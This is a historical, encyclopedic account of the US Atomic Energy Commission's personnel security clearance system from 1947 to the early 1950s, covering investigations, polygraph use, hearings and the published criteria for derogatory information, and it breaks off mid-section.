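# Security Clearances at the US Atomic Energy Commission: Criteria, Hearings and Reforms

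## What was a Q clearance, and who needed one?

A Q clearance was the full security clearance of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme from January 1947 to January 1975. It allowed a person to see the secret information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials that their job required. The AEC normally granted it only after federal investigators had looked into the person's past. Most investigations found nothing serious. For cases that raised doubts, the AEC developed a procedure of written notice, hearing and appeal over its first few years, and it published a list of the kinds of information that could count against someone. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, lost his clearance after the best known of these hearings, in 1954.

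The AEC got its powers from the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Five commissioners, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent, headed the agency, and a General Manager acted as its chief executive. At midnight on 31 December 1946, the AEC took over from the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organisation that had built the first atomic bombs.

### Private firms on government sites

Few of the people who made American nuclear weapons worked for the AEC. Section 4 of the Act made the agency the owner of every plant able to produce enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb, but let it hire firms to run them. General Electric made plutonium parts at Hanford in Washington State, Union Carbide made uranium parts at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Dow Chemical operated a weapons plant at Rocky Flats in Colorado. According to the AEC's own figure from 1953, about 92% of the people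 in the programme worked for private employers (Wulf, 1976, *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission*).

In weapons work the share grew quickly. A history by the Santa Fe Operations Office, the AEC's regional headquarters for weapons, counts 1,368 AEC employees and 9,494 contractor employees in mid-1950. Three years later there were 1,624 and 29,871. (The later count takes in some ordnance and construction workers whom the earlier one left out, so it somewhat overstates the growth.)

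In its ninth semiannual report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1951) said that keeping the wartime contractors was probably its most important administrative decision. Replacing them with government employees in 1947 might have slowed or stopped production. The agency reconsidered running the work itself on several later projects, and each time it judged that an experienced company would be faster. It also hoped that firms that learned the technology under contract would one day turn atomic energy into an ordinary competitive industry.

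So the AEC was mostly judging other employers' staff, and a refusal of clearance affected them differently from the AEC's own employees. *A Study of the Federal Industrial Personnel Security Programs* (Young, 1965) explains that an AEC employee who was refused clearance lost the job. A contractor's employee lost only access to secret data, and the firm could keep that person on if it had other work to offer. Some firms had no such work. Holmes & Narver, the Los Angeles engineering company that built the AEC's test site at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific, needed some form of AEC approval for everyone it hired under its contract, including labourers.

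### What the 1946 Act required

Section 10 of the Act created a legal category of secret called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the AEC decided it could publish without harming national security. Information fell into the category because of its subject matter alone, so an engineer working on a civilian power reactor could handle Restricted Data just as a bomb designer did. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could bring a death sentence if the jury recommended one. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a reference work on US secrecy rules, Congress carried the Manhattan Project's strict controls into peacetime.

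The conditions of access stood in section 10(b)(5)(B), and the rule for private firms came first. Before the AEC could sign a research agreement or a production contract, or license anyone to build or use nuclear equipment, the other party had to make a promise in writing. It had to keep every individual away from Restricted Data until two things had happened:

- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had investigated the individual and reported to the AEC on his or her "character, associations, and loyalty".
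- The AEC had determined that giving this individual access "will not endanger the common defense or security".

Private companies therefore took on the duty as a term of their contracts. Section 4 reinforced it by requiring production contractors to follow all the AEC's security regulations, submit to frequent inspection, and get the agency's consent before subcontracting.

The AEC could not hire staff until the FBI had reported on them, except in an emergency. Congress made a temporary exception for people who had worked under the Manhattan Engineer District. They could keep working with their existing access while the FBI conducted new investigations.

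Young notes that agencies customarily decided for themselves how to clear people, but that Congress would not leave the matter to the AEC's discretion. Even so, Congress left the AEC a great deal to decide. The FBI gathered the facts but had no say in the outcome. The AEC had to predict whether a person's access would do harm, so someone could be denied clearance without ever having broken a law. Section 10 did not explain how to weigh a drinking habit, a Communist cousin or an old conviction.

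Loyalty was only one of the three matters on which the FBI had to report. Officials of the period learned to distinguish loyalty, security risk and suitability, and Wulf explains the differences. Someone committed to destroying the American system of government is disloyal and therefore also a security risk. A loyal citizen who drinks too much or talks too freely may also be a security risk. Suitability means fitness for a job, so a clerk who often fails to turn up for work may be unsuitable for government employment without endangering any secret.

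### The types of clearance

Holmes & Narver's *Completion Report, Eniwetok Proving Ground Facilities* (1951) describes the system from a contractor's perspective and covers the firm's work from January 1949 to June 1951. The firm's security staff dealt with two basic approvals, "P" and "Q", and three variants of "Q".

| Type | What had to happen first | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| P approval | A search of government files for adverse information | AEC and military information up to Secret, but no Restricted Data |
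| Q clearance | A full FBI investigation | All classified information that the job required, including Restricted Data |
| QP | One application for both: the file search, then the full investigation | Work on a P approval until the Q clearance arrived |
| QR | An earlier Q clearance that had lapsed when the person left AEC work | The same as a Q clearance |
| QE | An emergency decision by a senior AEC or military official | The same as a Q clearance, before the FBI had finished |

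The firm asked for the emergency version only 13 times. After Congress replaced the 1946 Act in 1954, the AEC added an L clearance, a lower grade for people who needed access only to Restricted Data marked Confidential.

The Q clearance was slow and expensive, and the firm spent much of its effort putting it off. In early 1949 it sent men to the Pacific on P approvals based on a check of FBI, police and other files in the Los Angeles area. The check took a few days and missed anything on record elsewhere. The full FBI reports, which arrived later, contained "considerable derogatory information" about men already at work on the atoll. That August, AEC security officials at Los Alamos stopped most local checks and required a search of the FBI's central files in Washington by name and fingerprint, which increased the wait to at least 30 days.

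The AEC soon made exceptions again. From January 1950 it accepted local checks for people who had lived in Hawaii for ten years or more, and from November for labourers needed on an urgent grouting job. To save money, AEC officials also told the firm more than once to hold back Q applications for men who might leave before a cut-off date, after which everyone on the site would need a Q clearance. The date moved, construction expanded, and in the autumn of 1950 Holmes & Narver had to apply for Q clearances for nearly all its remaining P-approved men at once. None of this affected the rule on Restricted Data, since a P approval gave no access to it. But the firm had put men on a remote weapons site before anyone had looked closely at their pasts, and the adverse information came to light after they were there.

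### From questionnaire to investigation

An applicant at Holmes & Narver first had an ordinary job interview. If the personnel department wanted to go ahead, it gave the applicant a personal history questionnaire, a fingerprint card, a security acknowledgment to sign and an extract from the Atomic Energy Act. The questionnaire asked for details of past jobs, former addresses, citizenship and membership of organisations. Applicants almost always filled it in wrongly, so a security interviewer went through the entries with them and inspected their birth certificates or naturalisation papers, along with the military discharge of anyone who claimed service. Applicants were then photographed and fingerprinted and heard a security lecture, which was followed by a second one when they were hired. Typists made a clean copy of the forms, which the firm sent to the AEC's security branch in Los Angeles.

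The type of check depended on the job. Under the procedure the General Manager set in February 1947, workers building secret plants got a minimum check, which included a search of the FBI's central files. Anyone who needed access to Restricted Data got a full field investigation.

For five years the FBI did all the background investigations. In April 1952 Congress transferred investigations of most contractor employees to the Civil Service Commission, the federal government's personnel agency. The FBI continued to investigate the AEC's own staff, contractor employees in sensitive positions, and any case that suggested disloyalty. In the first year after the change, about two-thirds of the requests from the AEC's weapons offices went to the Civil Service Commission.

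A year later, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 164* (1953) wrote the division of labour between civil service investigators and the FBI into the Atomic Energy Act. If a civil service investigation turned up any sign of questionable loyalty, the FBI had to take over with a full field investigation. A majority of the AEC's commissioners had to certify which specific positions were important or sensitive enough for the FBI to handle from the start, and the President could transfer other groups to it. The investigator has changed again since then. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, the director of the Office of Personnel Management now makes the report, which still covers a person's character, associations and loyalty.

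### The polygraph at Oak Ridge

At one site, Oak Ridge, the AEC also had information about its workers from polygraph, or lie detector, tests. In 1945 Army officials there wanted to stop theft from the plant that produced finished enriched uranium. They considered radiation meters, fluoroscopes and physical searches, but chose the polygraph as the measure least likely to damage morale. The company running the plant objected at first, then agreed when the Army promised to use the tests to protect material and information and not to dig up irrelevant facts about people.

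Leonarde Keeler, the leading polygraph examiner of the time, supervised 690 tests in February 1946. Wulf reproduces the results from the AEC's records. The tests produced no adverse information about 498 people. Nine people admitted having taken product material, 75 admitted stealing tools or supplies, 22 had used aliases, and five thought they had given valuable information to outsiders. Five people objected to being tested, but four dropped their objections after an explanation. When the AEC took over in 1947, it continued the programme for selected groups at Oak Ridge.

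The polygraph's value for clearances was much less certain. The AEC asked a panel of five specialists in law, psychology, medicine and criminology about it. They thought it was most useful against pilfering and less certain to detect careless talk. They estimated that it gave accurate results in about 75% of cases and warned that a trained subversive could evade it.

The AEC reviewed 6,058 polygraph examinations from April to September 1952. The examiner saw no significant reaction in 5,850 of them, 80 produced unreadable charts, and 128 showed a reaction. The AEC cleared everyone with an unreadable chart and 102 of the 128 who had reacted. Of the other 26, nine received reprimands for minor matters. The remaining 17 were applicants who had seriously falsified their forms, and the contractor withdrew its clearance requests for them. No examination revealed membership of a subversive organisation.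 When AEC staff compared 5,662 of the results that showed no significant reaction with the investigation files, they found three cases in which investigators had caught a serious falsehood that the polygraph had missed.

The polygraph operator disputed this in an open letter, claiming that 600 of about 6,000 people had lied or held something back, that loose talk had fallen by 70%, and that the tests had kept spies out. The AEC replied that it could find no data to support any of these claims. Its own figures are also limited, because they come from a letter defending its decision to stop the tests, and because comparing polygraph charts with investigation files would miss anyone who deceived both. The AEC also did not test its assumption that investigators would have caught the 17 applicants anyway. But the figures do support its narrower conclusion that the polygraph added little to a background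 investigation.

The polygraph programme ended on 30 May 1953, partly because of its cost and partly because of the contractor system. Other federal agencies tested their own intelligence and security staff, but the AEC would have been testing a large and varied private workforce, which risked trouble over morale, recruitment and labour relations. The agency also rejected testing only people in the most sensitive posts, because it expected an infiltrator to aim for important work just outside them. It kept the polygraph for individual cases, where testing was voluntary and required the General Manager's permission.

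### The first reading

Investigation reports went at first to the AEC's Personnel Security Section, where a reader checked that each was complete and looked for derogatory information, the agency's term for anything that raised a question about a person's eligibility. If the reader found none, the Acting Director of Security granted the clearance. Otherwise, the file got a second reading. If the information seemed minor, the AEC cleared the person and notified the field office of it. Staff called these "invite cases" because the notice invited the office's attention to the file.

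Staff held any file with substantially derogatory information for more investigation or for a decision by the General Manager, who could clear the person on the "invite" basis, refuse clearance, or drop an applicant from consideration for the job. In rare cases the file went to the commissioners.

In April 1948 the General Manager gave the first review of files to the Managers of Operations, who headed the AEC's regional offices. He gave them nine interim criteria for deciding what information was substantially derogatory, a forerunner of the list that the AEC published the following January. A manager could now grant a clearance without asking Washington if the file raised no substantial doubt. By the end of 1950, such doubt had led the AEC to open a further review in only about 2,300 of some 200,000 cases. The General Manager kept the power to refuse or revoke a clearance.

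## Why did the AEC start giving people hearings?

The AEC's first hearings were for people who already worked in the nuclear programme. Congress had required the FBI to investigate the staff the agency took over from the Army, and the reports raised doubts about some who had handled secrets for years. At first the five commissioners tried to settle the hardest cases themselves. In April 1948 the agency adopted an interim procedure that let existing employees answer the doubts before a local board. Applicants got the same chance in September 1950.

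### The staff inherited from the Army

The Manhattan Engineer District gave nobody a hearing. When it refused someone a clearance, it ended the person's employment for administrative reasons or found less sensitive work for them, and it kept the refusal quiet. It also cleared many people it had doubts about, because few others could do the research. It regarded them as calculated risks, continued to investigate them, and kept some under surveillance.

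Workers in other war industries had slightly more protection. Young explains that officials could remove a suspected subversive from a defence plant without giving a reason or revealing their sources. But from November 1942, a dismissed worker had thirty days to write to an Army review board, which could order reinstatement if it found no just cause for the removal.

In November 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, that the pressures of war had forced him to hire some people with questionable backgrounds and associations. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the agency's official history of 1947 to 1952, Groves saw the new FBI investigations as a good justification for dismissing them. The AEC was reluctant because dismissing people who had worked on the project during the war would cause political trouble.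 Some of the cases were also still open because they were hard to judge, and the agency had no criteria of its own for judging them.

Thomas Jones, a former Los Alamos security officer, handled the AEC's security work in the first half of 1947. He had staff list inherited employees with questionable files so that the FBI could investigate them first. No written procedure entitled these people to learn what was in their files or to reply. One employee at Brookhaven National Laboratory was suspended for four months while the AEC considered the case.

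Lilienthal thought that denying a physicist a clearance was like giving them a police record, and that under the Constitution only an open court could do that. He dreaded the days when the commissioners had "to play God and decide on ex parte evidence of FBI detectives", meaning evidence from one side only. Around the same time, Secretary of War Robert Patterson asked the AEC to support a law allowing the agency and the armed services to dismiss employees summarily in the interests of national security. The commissioners reluctantly agreed but reasserted their right to have any dismissal reviewed.

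### Two lawyers and thirteen cases

In June 1947 Lilienthal asked two lawyers, Archibald Alexander and Robert Finley, to examine how the agency was deciding doubtful cases. They reviewed 67 cases with derogatory information and concluded that the staff had done "substantial justice", but they wanted precise written standards, tighter administration, and an appeal for anyone the AEC was about to refuse clearance. They expected the agency to process 74,000 clearances that year, about 250 of them with derogatory information.

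Alexander and Finley also urged the AEC to let people explain or contradict what the FBI had reported, either in writing or at a formal hearing. They were wary of a right to a hearing, however, because it might go far beyond existing government practice and always carried a risk of exposing the FBI's sources. Replies mattered because the person named in a report was often better placed to point out a mistake in it than the two lawyers, who could judge from the agency's procedures whether officials had treated the reports sensibly.

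Before the AEC acted on this advice, the commissioners had to decide the cases that had been waiting since January. Hewlett and Duncan describe hours of anguished discussion in late July and early August 1947. A special panel of outside experts had recommended clearing the Brookhaven employee, while stressing the risks. The commissioners followed the panel's recommendation by four votes to one, after a session in which Lewis Strauss, the commissioner most concerned with security, had seemed ready to end their record of unanimous votes. They considered thirteen cases in those weeks, clearing three people, refusing six and postponing four. They recommended further administrative hearings for three of the six.

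The five commissioners, who were also responsible for bomb production and reactor research, could not keep doing this. By November 1947 the FBI had more than 6,000 AEC requests pending, and the AEC's security staff had almost 7,000 finished investigations still to read.

### The informal interview

The AEC had used a simpler way of settling doubts since May 1947, when the General Manager began appointing temporary boards to advise on individual cases. One of these boards introduced the informal interview, which the AEC later made a regular part of its system. In these interviews, a representative of an AEC security office discussed parts of the investigation report with the person it concerned.

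The AEC used the interview either when a damaging report might have an innocent explanation that officials could verify, or when the conversation might produce information that would justify or allow a fuller investigation. After the interview, the security office reported to the regional Manager of Operations, who could grant the clearance, ask for more investigation, or recommend a formal hearing.

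Officials skipped the interview when the evidence appeared so serious that a conversation clearly would not resolve the doubt. This was a sensible way to save time, but it relied on the security staff to recognise which reports a person might be able to explain. In the interview, the person met with an official from the office handling the case, and no outside panel judged the answers. The interview was best suited to cases of mistaken identity or a misunderstood event, where a few facts could settle the matter.

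### The first Personnel Security Review Board

In July 1947 the commissioners adopted a recommendation to create a Personnel Security Review Board. The General Advisory Committee, the panel of scientists that advised the AEC, had suggested the board because it wanted distinguished jurists to review the difficult cases in a judicial manner. The commissioners formally approved the five-member board on 4 December. Owen Roberts, a former associate justice of the Supreme Court, agreed to chair it.

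By then the agency also needed protection from Congress. That June, Representative J. Parnell Thomas, chairman of the House Un-American Activities Committee, had published an article in *Liberty* magazine claiming that Communist suspects had "heavily infested" the plants and laboratories at Oak Ridge. Thomas wanted to return the whole programme to the Army, and six bills to do so were pending. Investigators for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC in Congress, went to Oak Ridge and did not find the glaring failures Thomas had described, but they concluded that about fifteen laboratory employees should lose their jobs for security reasons.

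The Joint Committee's chairman, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, feared that Thomas would next look into the pasts of atomic workers, and called a special meeting on 28 November 1947 to find out how vulnerable the AEC was. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Admiral John Gingrich, the AEC's new director of security, admitted that some decisions to clear former Manhattan project staff were hard to defend. Other cases were still undecided because the procedures were so cumbersome. Carroll Wilson, the General Manager, presented the planned review board to the committee as a remedy. Its advice on doubtful cases would provide precedents from which the staff could develop uniform standards. An independent board would therefore help the AEC defend its clearances to Congress and give employees a fairer review.

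The board could set its own procedures, make its own inquiries, question the agency's staff and read its records. It could hold hearings but did not have to. Its conclusions were only advice, and Commissioner William Waymack assured the staff that the Commission was not giving up its responsibilities. The commissioners sometimes rejected the board's advice. In June 1948 the board advised them to delay a decision on Edward Condon, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, whom Thomas's committee had attacked, but they let Condon keep his clearance.

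The board examined individual cases and spent two days at Oak Ridge to see how the system worked. When Roberts read the agency's draft criteria in late June 1948, he was satisfied with the definition of loyalty but not with those of character and associations. He thought these mattered because carelessness or a difficult personality could also make someone a security risk, and he wanted "associations" to be broad enough to cover a husband or wife. His comments matched the experience of the local boards, where character and associations were already the most common subjects at hearings by the end of April.

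The members resigned in the summer of 1948, and the board stopped work in September. The AEC announced a permanent successor on 10 March 1949. The agency had no Personnel Security Review Board in Washington for about six months, even though its new interim procedure provided for employees to appeal to one.

### The interim procedure of April 1948

The AEC adopted that procedure on 15 April 1948, the same day it gave its regional managers the power to grant routine clearances. The procedure covered AEC and contractor employees already in the programme. Hewlett and Duncan note that the Army, the Navy and other defence agencies already had appeal boards, though their rules varied. The AEC started with existing staff because they already had access to Restricted Data, and some had skills that would be hard to replace.

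An employee whose clearance was in doubt could now expect:

- a notice giving the reasons in as much detail as possible;
- a chance to answer in writing;
- a hearing before a three-member local board, with a lawyer, witnesses and other evidence if the employee wished;
- an appeal to the review board in Washington if the regional manager's recommendation was unfavourable.

The General Manager still made the final decision. The regional manager chose the local board, whose members needed a clearance but did not have to work for the AEC or a contractor. A physicist's case could therefore go before another physicist, who might know whether a suspicious foreign contact was part of ordinary scientific work.

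The hearing procedure had two large omissions. Applicants had no right to a hearing, and employees could not question people whom the FBI had designated as confidential informants. An employee might have to answer the most damaging statement in the file without knowing that it came from a former colleague.

The AEC usually let people keep their access while it reviewed their clearance, but it suspended some before the review was finished. When it suspended scientists at Oak Ridge in 1948, their colleagues complained. The Brookhaven case had already shown how much a suspension could harm someone whom the agency would eventually clear. A hearing did little to reduce that harm if it took place months after the suspension.

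The agency's scientific advisers had broader complaints. At a meeting of the General Advisory Committee on 6 June 1948, the chemist Glenn Seaborg said that security was straining the AEC's relations with scientists. Oppenheimer, who chaired the committee, blamed obscure policy, an uninformed public, poor provisions in the Act, timid or unimaginative security staff and unsound relations with Congress. He wanted the agency to concentrate on people who could be dangerous rather than on routine investigations. The physicist Enrico Fermi called security a ridiculous fetish. He suspected that a statistical study of the people the agency had dismissed, refused or suspended would show how inadequate the system was.

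These criticisms were mostly about officials' judgments, and a hearing could only partly answer them. An employee could use it to correct a false report. But if a report was true, for instance that a chemist's brother was a Communist, the result still depended on how much risk the AEC would accept. Oppenheimer told the meeting that there should be enough courage to take a reasonable risk in favour of an individual.

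### The Frank Graham case

Lilienthal agreed that courage was needed and soon had a chance to show it. A person with a record of Communist Party membership had applied for one of the AEC's research fellowships, which involved no secret work. Lilienthal and three other commissioners agreed to award the fellowship. Strauss objected that the government might be training people it could never employ, and that each such award took a place from another candidate. The AEC's lawyers found that the law required no clearance for someone without access to Restricted Data, and in October 1948 the agency told Hickenlooper that this was its policy.

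Frank Graham's case was harder because this time a clearance was at stake. Graham was president of the University of North Carolina and headed the Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies, an association of Southern universities that worked with the AEC's laboratory at Oak Ridge. In December 1948 the Commission cleared him against the recommendation of its security advisers.

The AEC published its reasons. The commissioners accepted that Graham, while campaigning for academic freedom and human rights, had sometimes associated with people and organisations under Communist influence. They held that such associations were only evidence, and that officials had to use common sense in weighing them. They judged Graham's purposes to be in keeping with American traditions and saw no sign that these contacts had damaged his integrity or made him sympathetic to Communism.

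This reasoning gave employees a good argument for a hearing. An FBI report could list the organisations someone had joined, but it might contain little about why they had joined or what they had done there. The commissioners could judge Graham's motives from his long public career, but a machinist or a junior chemist with the same memberships would usually have to explain them in person and bring witnesses to confirm the explanation.

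The decision did not require the AEC to treat every case this way. In January 1949, within weeks of clearing Graham, the agency published its criteria for derogatory information, which included a person's associations.

### Hearings for applicants

Until September 1950 the AEC decided on applicants from the investigation report alone, and applicants could not appeal. Some local security offices also talked privately with employers about applicants whose character or habits raised doubts. If the employer lost interest and withdrew the clearance request, the AEC never had to make a decision, and the applicant had nothing to challenge.

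Roberts had been inclined to deny applicants an appeal because, he thought, private companies did not tell people why they had turned them down, and the AEC had no reason to act differently. There were other reasons not to offer appeals. Applicants had no access to lose, and employers could often hire someone else. The agency was also short of staff to read reports, let alone hold more hearings, and every hearing carried the risk to FBI sources that Alexander and Finley had described.

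But the comparison with a private company was weak. A private company does not usually investigate an engineer's loyalty with federal agents before rejecting him. The AEC also owned the country's main nuclear plants, so a specialist it refused could not simply apply to a competitor. Roberts himself recognised that a refusal implied a slur on the applicant's loyalty. His board suggested combining the job application and the security form, and stating in bold print that the agency would consider aptitude, training and experience as well as character, associations and loyalty. This would have made the reason for a rejection less obvious to outsiders, but it would not have helped an applicant whose file contained a mistake.

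Applicants arguably needed a hearing more than employees did. A laboratory knew its staff and could speak for their work and behaviour, while the AEC might know an applicant only through a questionnaire and an FBI report. Refusals could also hurt the agency. In a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in September 1948, Lilienthal said that outstanding people were increasingly reluctant to work for the government because they feared exposing themselves and their careers to misunderstanding. A hearing offered some protection to people deciding whether to apply.

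On 19 September 1950 the AEC extended the procedure to applicants for its own jobs and for contractor jobs that required access to Restricted Data. It also stopped local offices from discussing doubtful cases with employers unless Washington specifically authorised it. This restriction protected applicants from losing a job through a private conversation, but it sent more cases through the slow and expensive formal process.

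The agency took on this work just as it was expanding. In July 1950 President Truman asked Congress for another $260 million for atomic construction. That November the Atomic Energy Commission announced the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, which was expected to need 8,000 workers in its first six months. At the AEC's weapons offices, the number of cases heading towards a hearing rose markedly after the change.

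## What counted against a person?

The AEC published a list of the main kinds of derogatory information so that its regional managers would judge files by the same standards. The first version, *AEC Criteria for Determining Eligibility for Personnel Security Clearance*, appeared on 5 January 1949. The law professor Walter Gellhorn reprinted it the next year in a book that called for fairer procedures. On 17 November 1950 the AEC issued a revision to accompany its new hearing rules, which relied heavily on the managers' judgment. The revised list had 18 items, up from nine in the interim criteria of April 1948. Ten of the 18 concerned political beliefs or ties to particular people, organisations or countries.

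### Category A

The AEC divided the revised list into two categories. Information in Category A created a presumption that the person was a security risk. An item applied if officials had grounds for a "reasonable belief" that it was true, a much lower standard than criminal courts use.

The first four items covered the person's husband or wife as well. They applied to anyone who had:

1. committed or attempted sabotage, espionage, treason or sedition, or helped someone else to do so;
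2. associated with foreign spies, with people reliably reported as suspected spies, or with representatives of nations whose interests might be hostile to those of the United States (chance meetings and normal business or official contacts did not ordinarily count);
3. joined an organisation that the Attorney General had declared totalitarian, fascist, communist or otherwise subversive, unless they left when the Attorney General identified it or showed in some other way that they rejected its aims; or taken part in such an organisation before the declaration, in a role in which they should have known those aims;
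4. advocated, in public or in private, a violent revolution to change the American form of government.

The other five concerned only the person under investigation:

5. deliberate omission or falsification of significant information in a security questionnaire or personal history statement;
6. violation or disregard of security regulations, to a degree that would endanger the country's defence or security;
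7. a legal finding of insanity, commitment to an asylum, or treatment for a serious mental or neurological disorder, without evidence of a cure;
8. felony convictions that indicated habitual criminal tendencies;
9. habitual and excessive use of alcohol or drugs, without adequate evidence of rehabilitation.

### Category B

Category B information did not create a presumption automatically. Officials first had to weigh the extent of the person's activities and their attitudes and convictions. The first seven items again covered a spouse:

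1. a sympathetic interest in totalitarian, fascist, communist or other subversive ideologies;
2. a sympathetic association with members of the Communist Party, or with leading members of an organisation on the Attorney General's list;
3. identification with a front for a subversive group, if the person's own views were sympathetic to subversive "lines" or coincided with them;
4. identification with an organisation that subversives had infiltrated, if the person held such views or if their other activities suggested sympathy with the infiltrators;
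5. a spouse, parent, brother, sister or child living in a nation that might be hostile to the United States, or in its satellites or occupied areas, if the person's own views or activities fitted a subversive line;
6. a close continuing association with friends, relatives or others who had subversive interests or associations;
7. a close association of this kind that distance had interrupted, if the two people would probably renew contact.

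The last two concerned the person alone:

8. conscientious objection to military service in wartime, unless the reasons were clearly religious;
9. unreliability, an inability to keep important matters confidential, wilful or gross carelessness with secrets, abuse of trust, dishonesty, or homosexuality.

The text told managers to refer cases in both categories to the Director of Security in Washington.

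### Two invented cases

Suppose an electrician applies for work at Hanford in 1951. His questionnaire omits a job he held for five months in 1946, and investigators learn that the employer fired him for stealing tools. Category A applies if he left the job out deliberately. The AEC's text said officials could often fairly infer this when the missing fact was unfavourable, so they start by presuming he is a security risk, even though the theft was minor and five years old.

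In an interview, the electrician insists he listed the job. The contractor still has his handwritten draft, which includes it, and the typist skipped the line when making the clean copy. The omission was not deliberate, so the presumption no longer applies. Officials must still consider the theft as dishonesty under Category B, but they find a single incident followed by five years of steady work and good references. The AEC grants the clearance. Without the draft, the electrician would have had only his word against an inference the criteria allowed, and the AEC would probably have refused him.

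Suppose a chemist at Brookhaven has a sister in the Communist Party. They live a thousand miles apart but write every week, which is enough to count as a close continuing association under Category B. Officials then have to examine the relationship. The letters are mostly about their parents' health. The chemist told the laboratory's director about his sister's politics when he was hired, and colleagues confirm that he disagrees with her. His research is important, and the laboratory would need a year to replace him.

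The AEC clears the chemist, but it might refuse a filing clerk with the same sister and the same letters, because the criteria told officials to weigh the loss of someone's services against the risk of clearing them. It might also have refused the chemist if he had concealed his sister's membership or shared her politics.

### What "common-sense judgment" meant

The Atomic Energy Commission described a clearance decision as an "over-all, common-sense judgment" based on all the relevant information. *Criteria for Determining Eligibility for Access to Restricted Data*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still uses the phrase but replaces "over-all" with "comprehensive".

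An official reviewing a file had to look beyond the investigation report. The official considered whether the person would handle Restricted Data directly or only work near areas that contained it, what the job involved, and whether the person had worked in the programme before. Favourable information also counted, including the opinions of responsible people who could vouch for the person's integrity. The General Manager could also consult AEC staff and the contractor.

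A match with the list therefore raised a doubt about someone's eligibility but did not decide the case. The list was also deliberately incomplete. The AEC said it contained the principal types of derogatory information, and a manager could treat other facts as derogatory too. This let the AEC deal with risks that nobody had foreseen, but it also meant that people could not read the list and be sure that nothing in their past would count against them.

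The instructions contained two tests that could conflict. An official had to deny clearance unless satisfied that granting it would not endanger the common defence or security. But the official also had to balance "any possible risks" against the harm of losing the person, which implies that some risk is acceptable. Managers could therefore rely on the first test if they were cautious or the second if they were short of physicists. The AEC's criteria also had no general formula for discounting old conduct, though several items allowed for a cure, rehabilitation or a break with an organisation. The Defense Department's programme for its own contractors was more explicit, listing factors that officials could consider, including how serious and recent the conduct was, why the person had done it, and how likely they were to do it again.

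In practice, the balance depended partly on how hard an employer was prepared to argue. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit wrote in *The Security Officer* that a security officer's first reaction to a doubtful file was to ask why the laboratory did not hire someone else. Officers learned that scientists would not accept this, because each scientist had particular abilities that were hard to replace. Laboratories pressed for further investigation even if the clearance took a year or more. Few construction labourers would have had an employer willing to wait that long.

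The harm done by refusing clearances was also difficult to see from a single file. In *Strengthening the Basis of National Security*, the directors of the American Association for the Advancement of Science warned that the more completely officials reduced the danger of leaks, the more they risked interfering with scientific progress, which could weaken the technical superiority on which the country's defence relied. The AEC partly addressed this by instructing officials to weigh the harm of losing the person under review, but they could not easily count the scientists who had decided never to apply.

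### Guilt by association

The items on associations drew much of the criticism. The AEC could not have left them out, since Congress had required the FBI to report on every person's associations. There was also a practical case for them, because an agency that waited for proof of espionage might not act until the secrets were gone. In February 1950, for example, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Communist who had passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos.

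The harder problem was deciding what an association proved. The federal loyalty programme of 1947, which covered government employees, had already used the term "sympathetic association" for ties to organisations and groups, chiefly those that the Attorney General had designated as subversive. The AEC also used it for ties to individual members of the Communist Party, but did not say how an official should recognise sympathy. A physicist might have lunch every day with a Communist colleague because they shared a laboratory or because they shared a political cause, and investigators could establish that the lunches took place much more easily than they could establish the reason for them.

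The criteria for front organisations and infiltrated groups had a similar weakness. They applied when a person's views coincided with a subversive "line", even if the person had not taken those views from the party. For example, American Communists campaigned against racial segregation, and so did many people who had no interest in Communism. The revised criteria allowed managers to consider a person's reasons, as the commissioners had done for Frank Graham, but did not specify how much weight to give a good reason.

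Past membership could be even harder to excuse. Category A made an exception for people who left an organisation when the Attorney General declared it subversive, but the clause on taking part in a group before the declaration had none. Someone who helped run a group in 1938 and left in 1940 could still face a presumption of risk in 1950 if officials thought the person should have known its aims at the time. Wulf lists this clause among those that applied to Oppenheimer.

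Scientists also complained that officials read the criteria too broadly. They said the derogatory information in some refusals included past membership of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which had 40,000 scientist members, or a brother who had learned Russian. Neither fact matches any item on the 1950 list. If these accounts were accurate, the list was still better than no published standard, because an applicant could point out that the allegation fitted none of its categories. But the manager could go beyond the list, which weakened that argument.

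The AEC said it wanted to protect the programme in a way consistent with American ideas of justice and citizens' rights. It told officials to weigh associations in context. Casual meetings and ordinary business contacts did not usually count against a person, and officials had to give favourable information "due recognition". These instructions were the AEC's best defence, and they answered the charge that it automatically treated association as guilt. However, they gave people much less protection where Category A already presumed a risk.

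### Husbands, wives and relatives abroad

A person's spouse could directly create a presumption of risk. If a machinist's wife had joined a listed organisation, his own case fell into Category A, even if he had never attended a meeting. This made some sense, because married people may confide in each other and a foreign agent might approach one through the other. But the presumption applied before anyone had looked at the marriage or asked whether the machinist talked about his work at home.

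The AEC could find a close continuing association with other relatives or with friends if they and the person lived at the same premises, visited frequently or communicated frequently by any means. A woman who telephoned her Communist father every Sunday met the test. Moving to another state would not necessarily help her, since an interrupted relationship still counted if it was likely to resume. The criteria gave people a reason to cut off their families, because it was easier to prove that a relationship had ended than that it was harmless.

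The item on relatives abroad had a different flaw. It applied only when the employee's own views or activities fitted a subversive line, although the danger it addressed did not depend on the employee's politics. The AEC explained that a hostile government might pressure relatives within its reach to make an employee reveal secrets or commit sabotage. A Hungarian refugee who hated Communism could be just as vulnerable if her parents still lived in Budapest. The condition protected many immigrants from suspicion, but it also excluded some of the people to whom the AEC's reason most applied. A manager worried about the refugee could still use the power to go beyond the list.

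### Personal conduct and Executive Order 10450

The AEC's criteria covered personal failings as well as politics because the 1946 Act required a report on character. Some failings, such as carelessness with classified papers, were direct evidence of how someone would protect secrets. To treat drinking or sexual conduct as relevant, the AEC also had to predict what it might lead the person to say or do.

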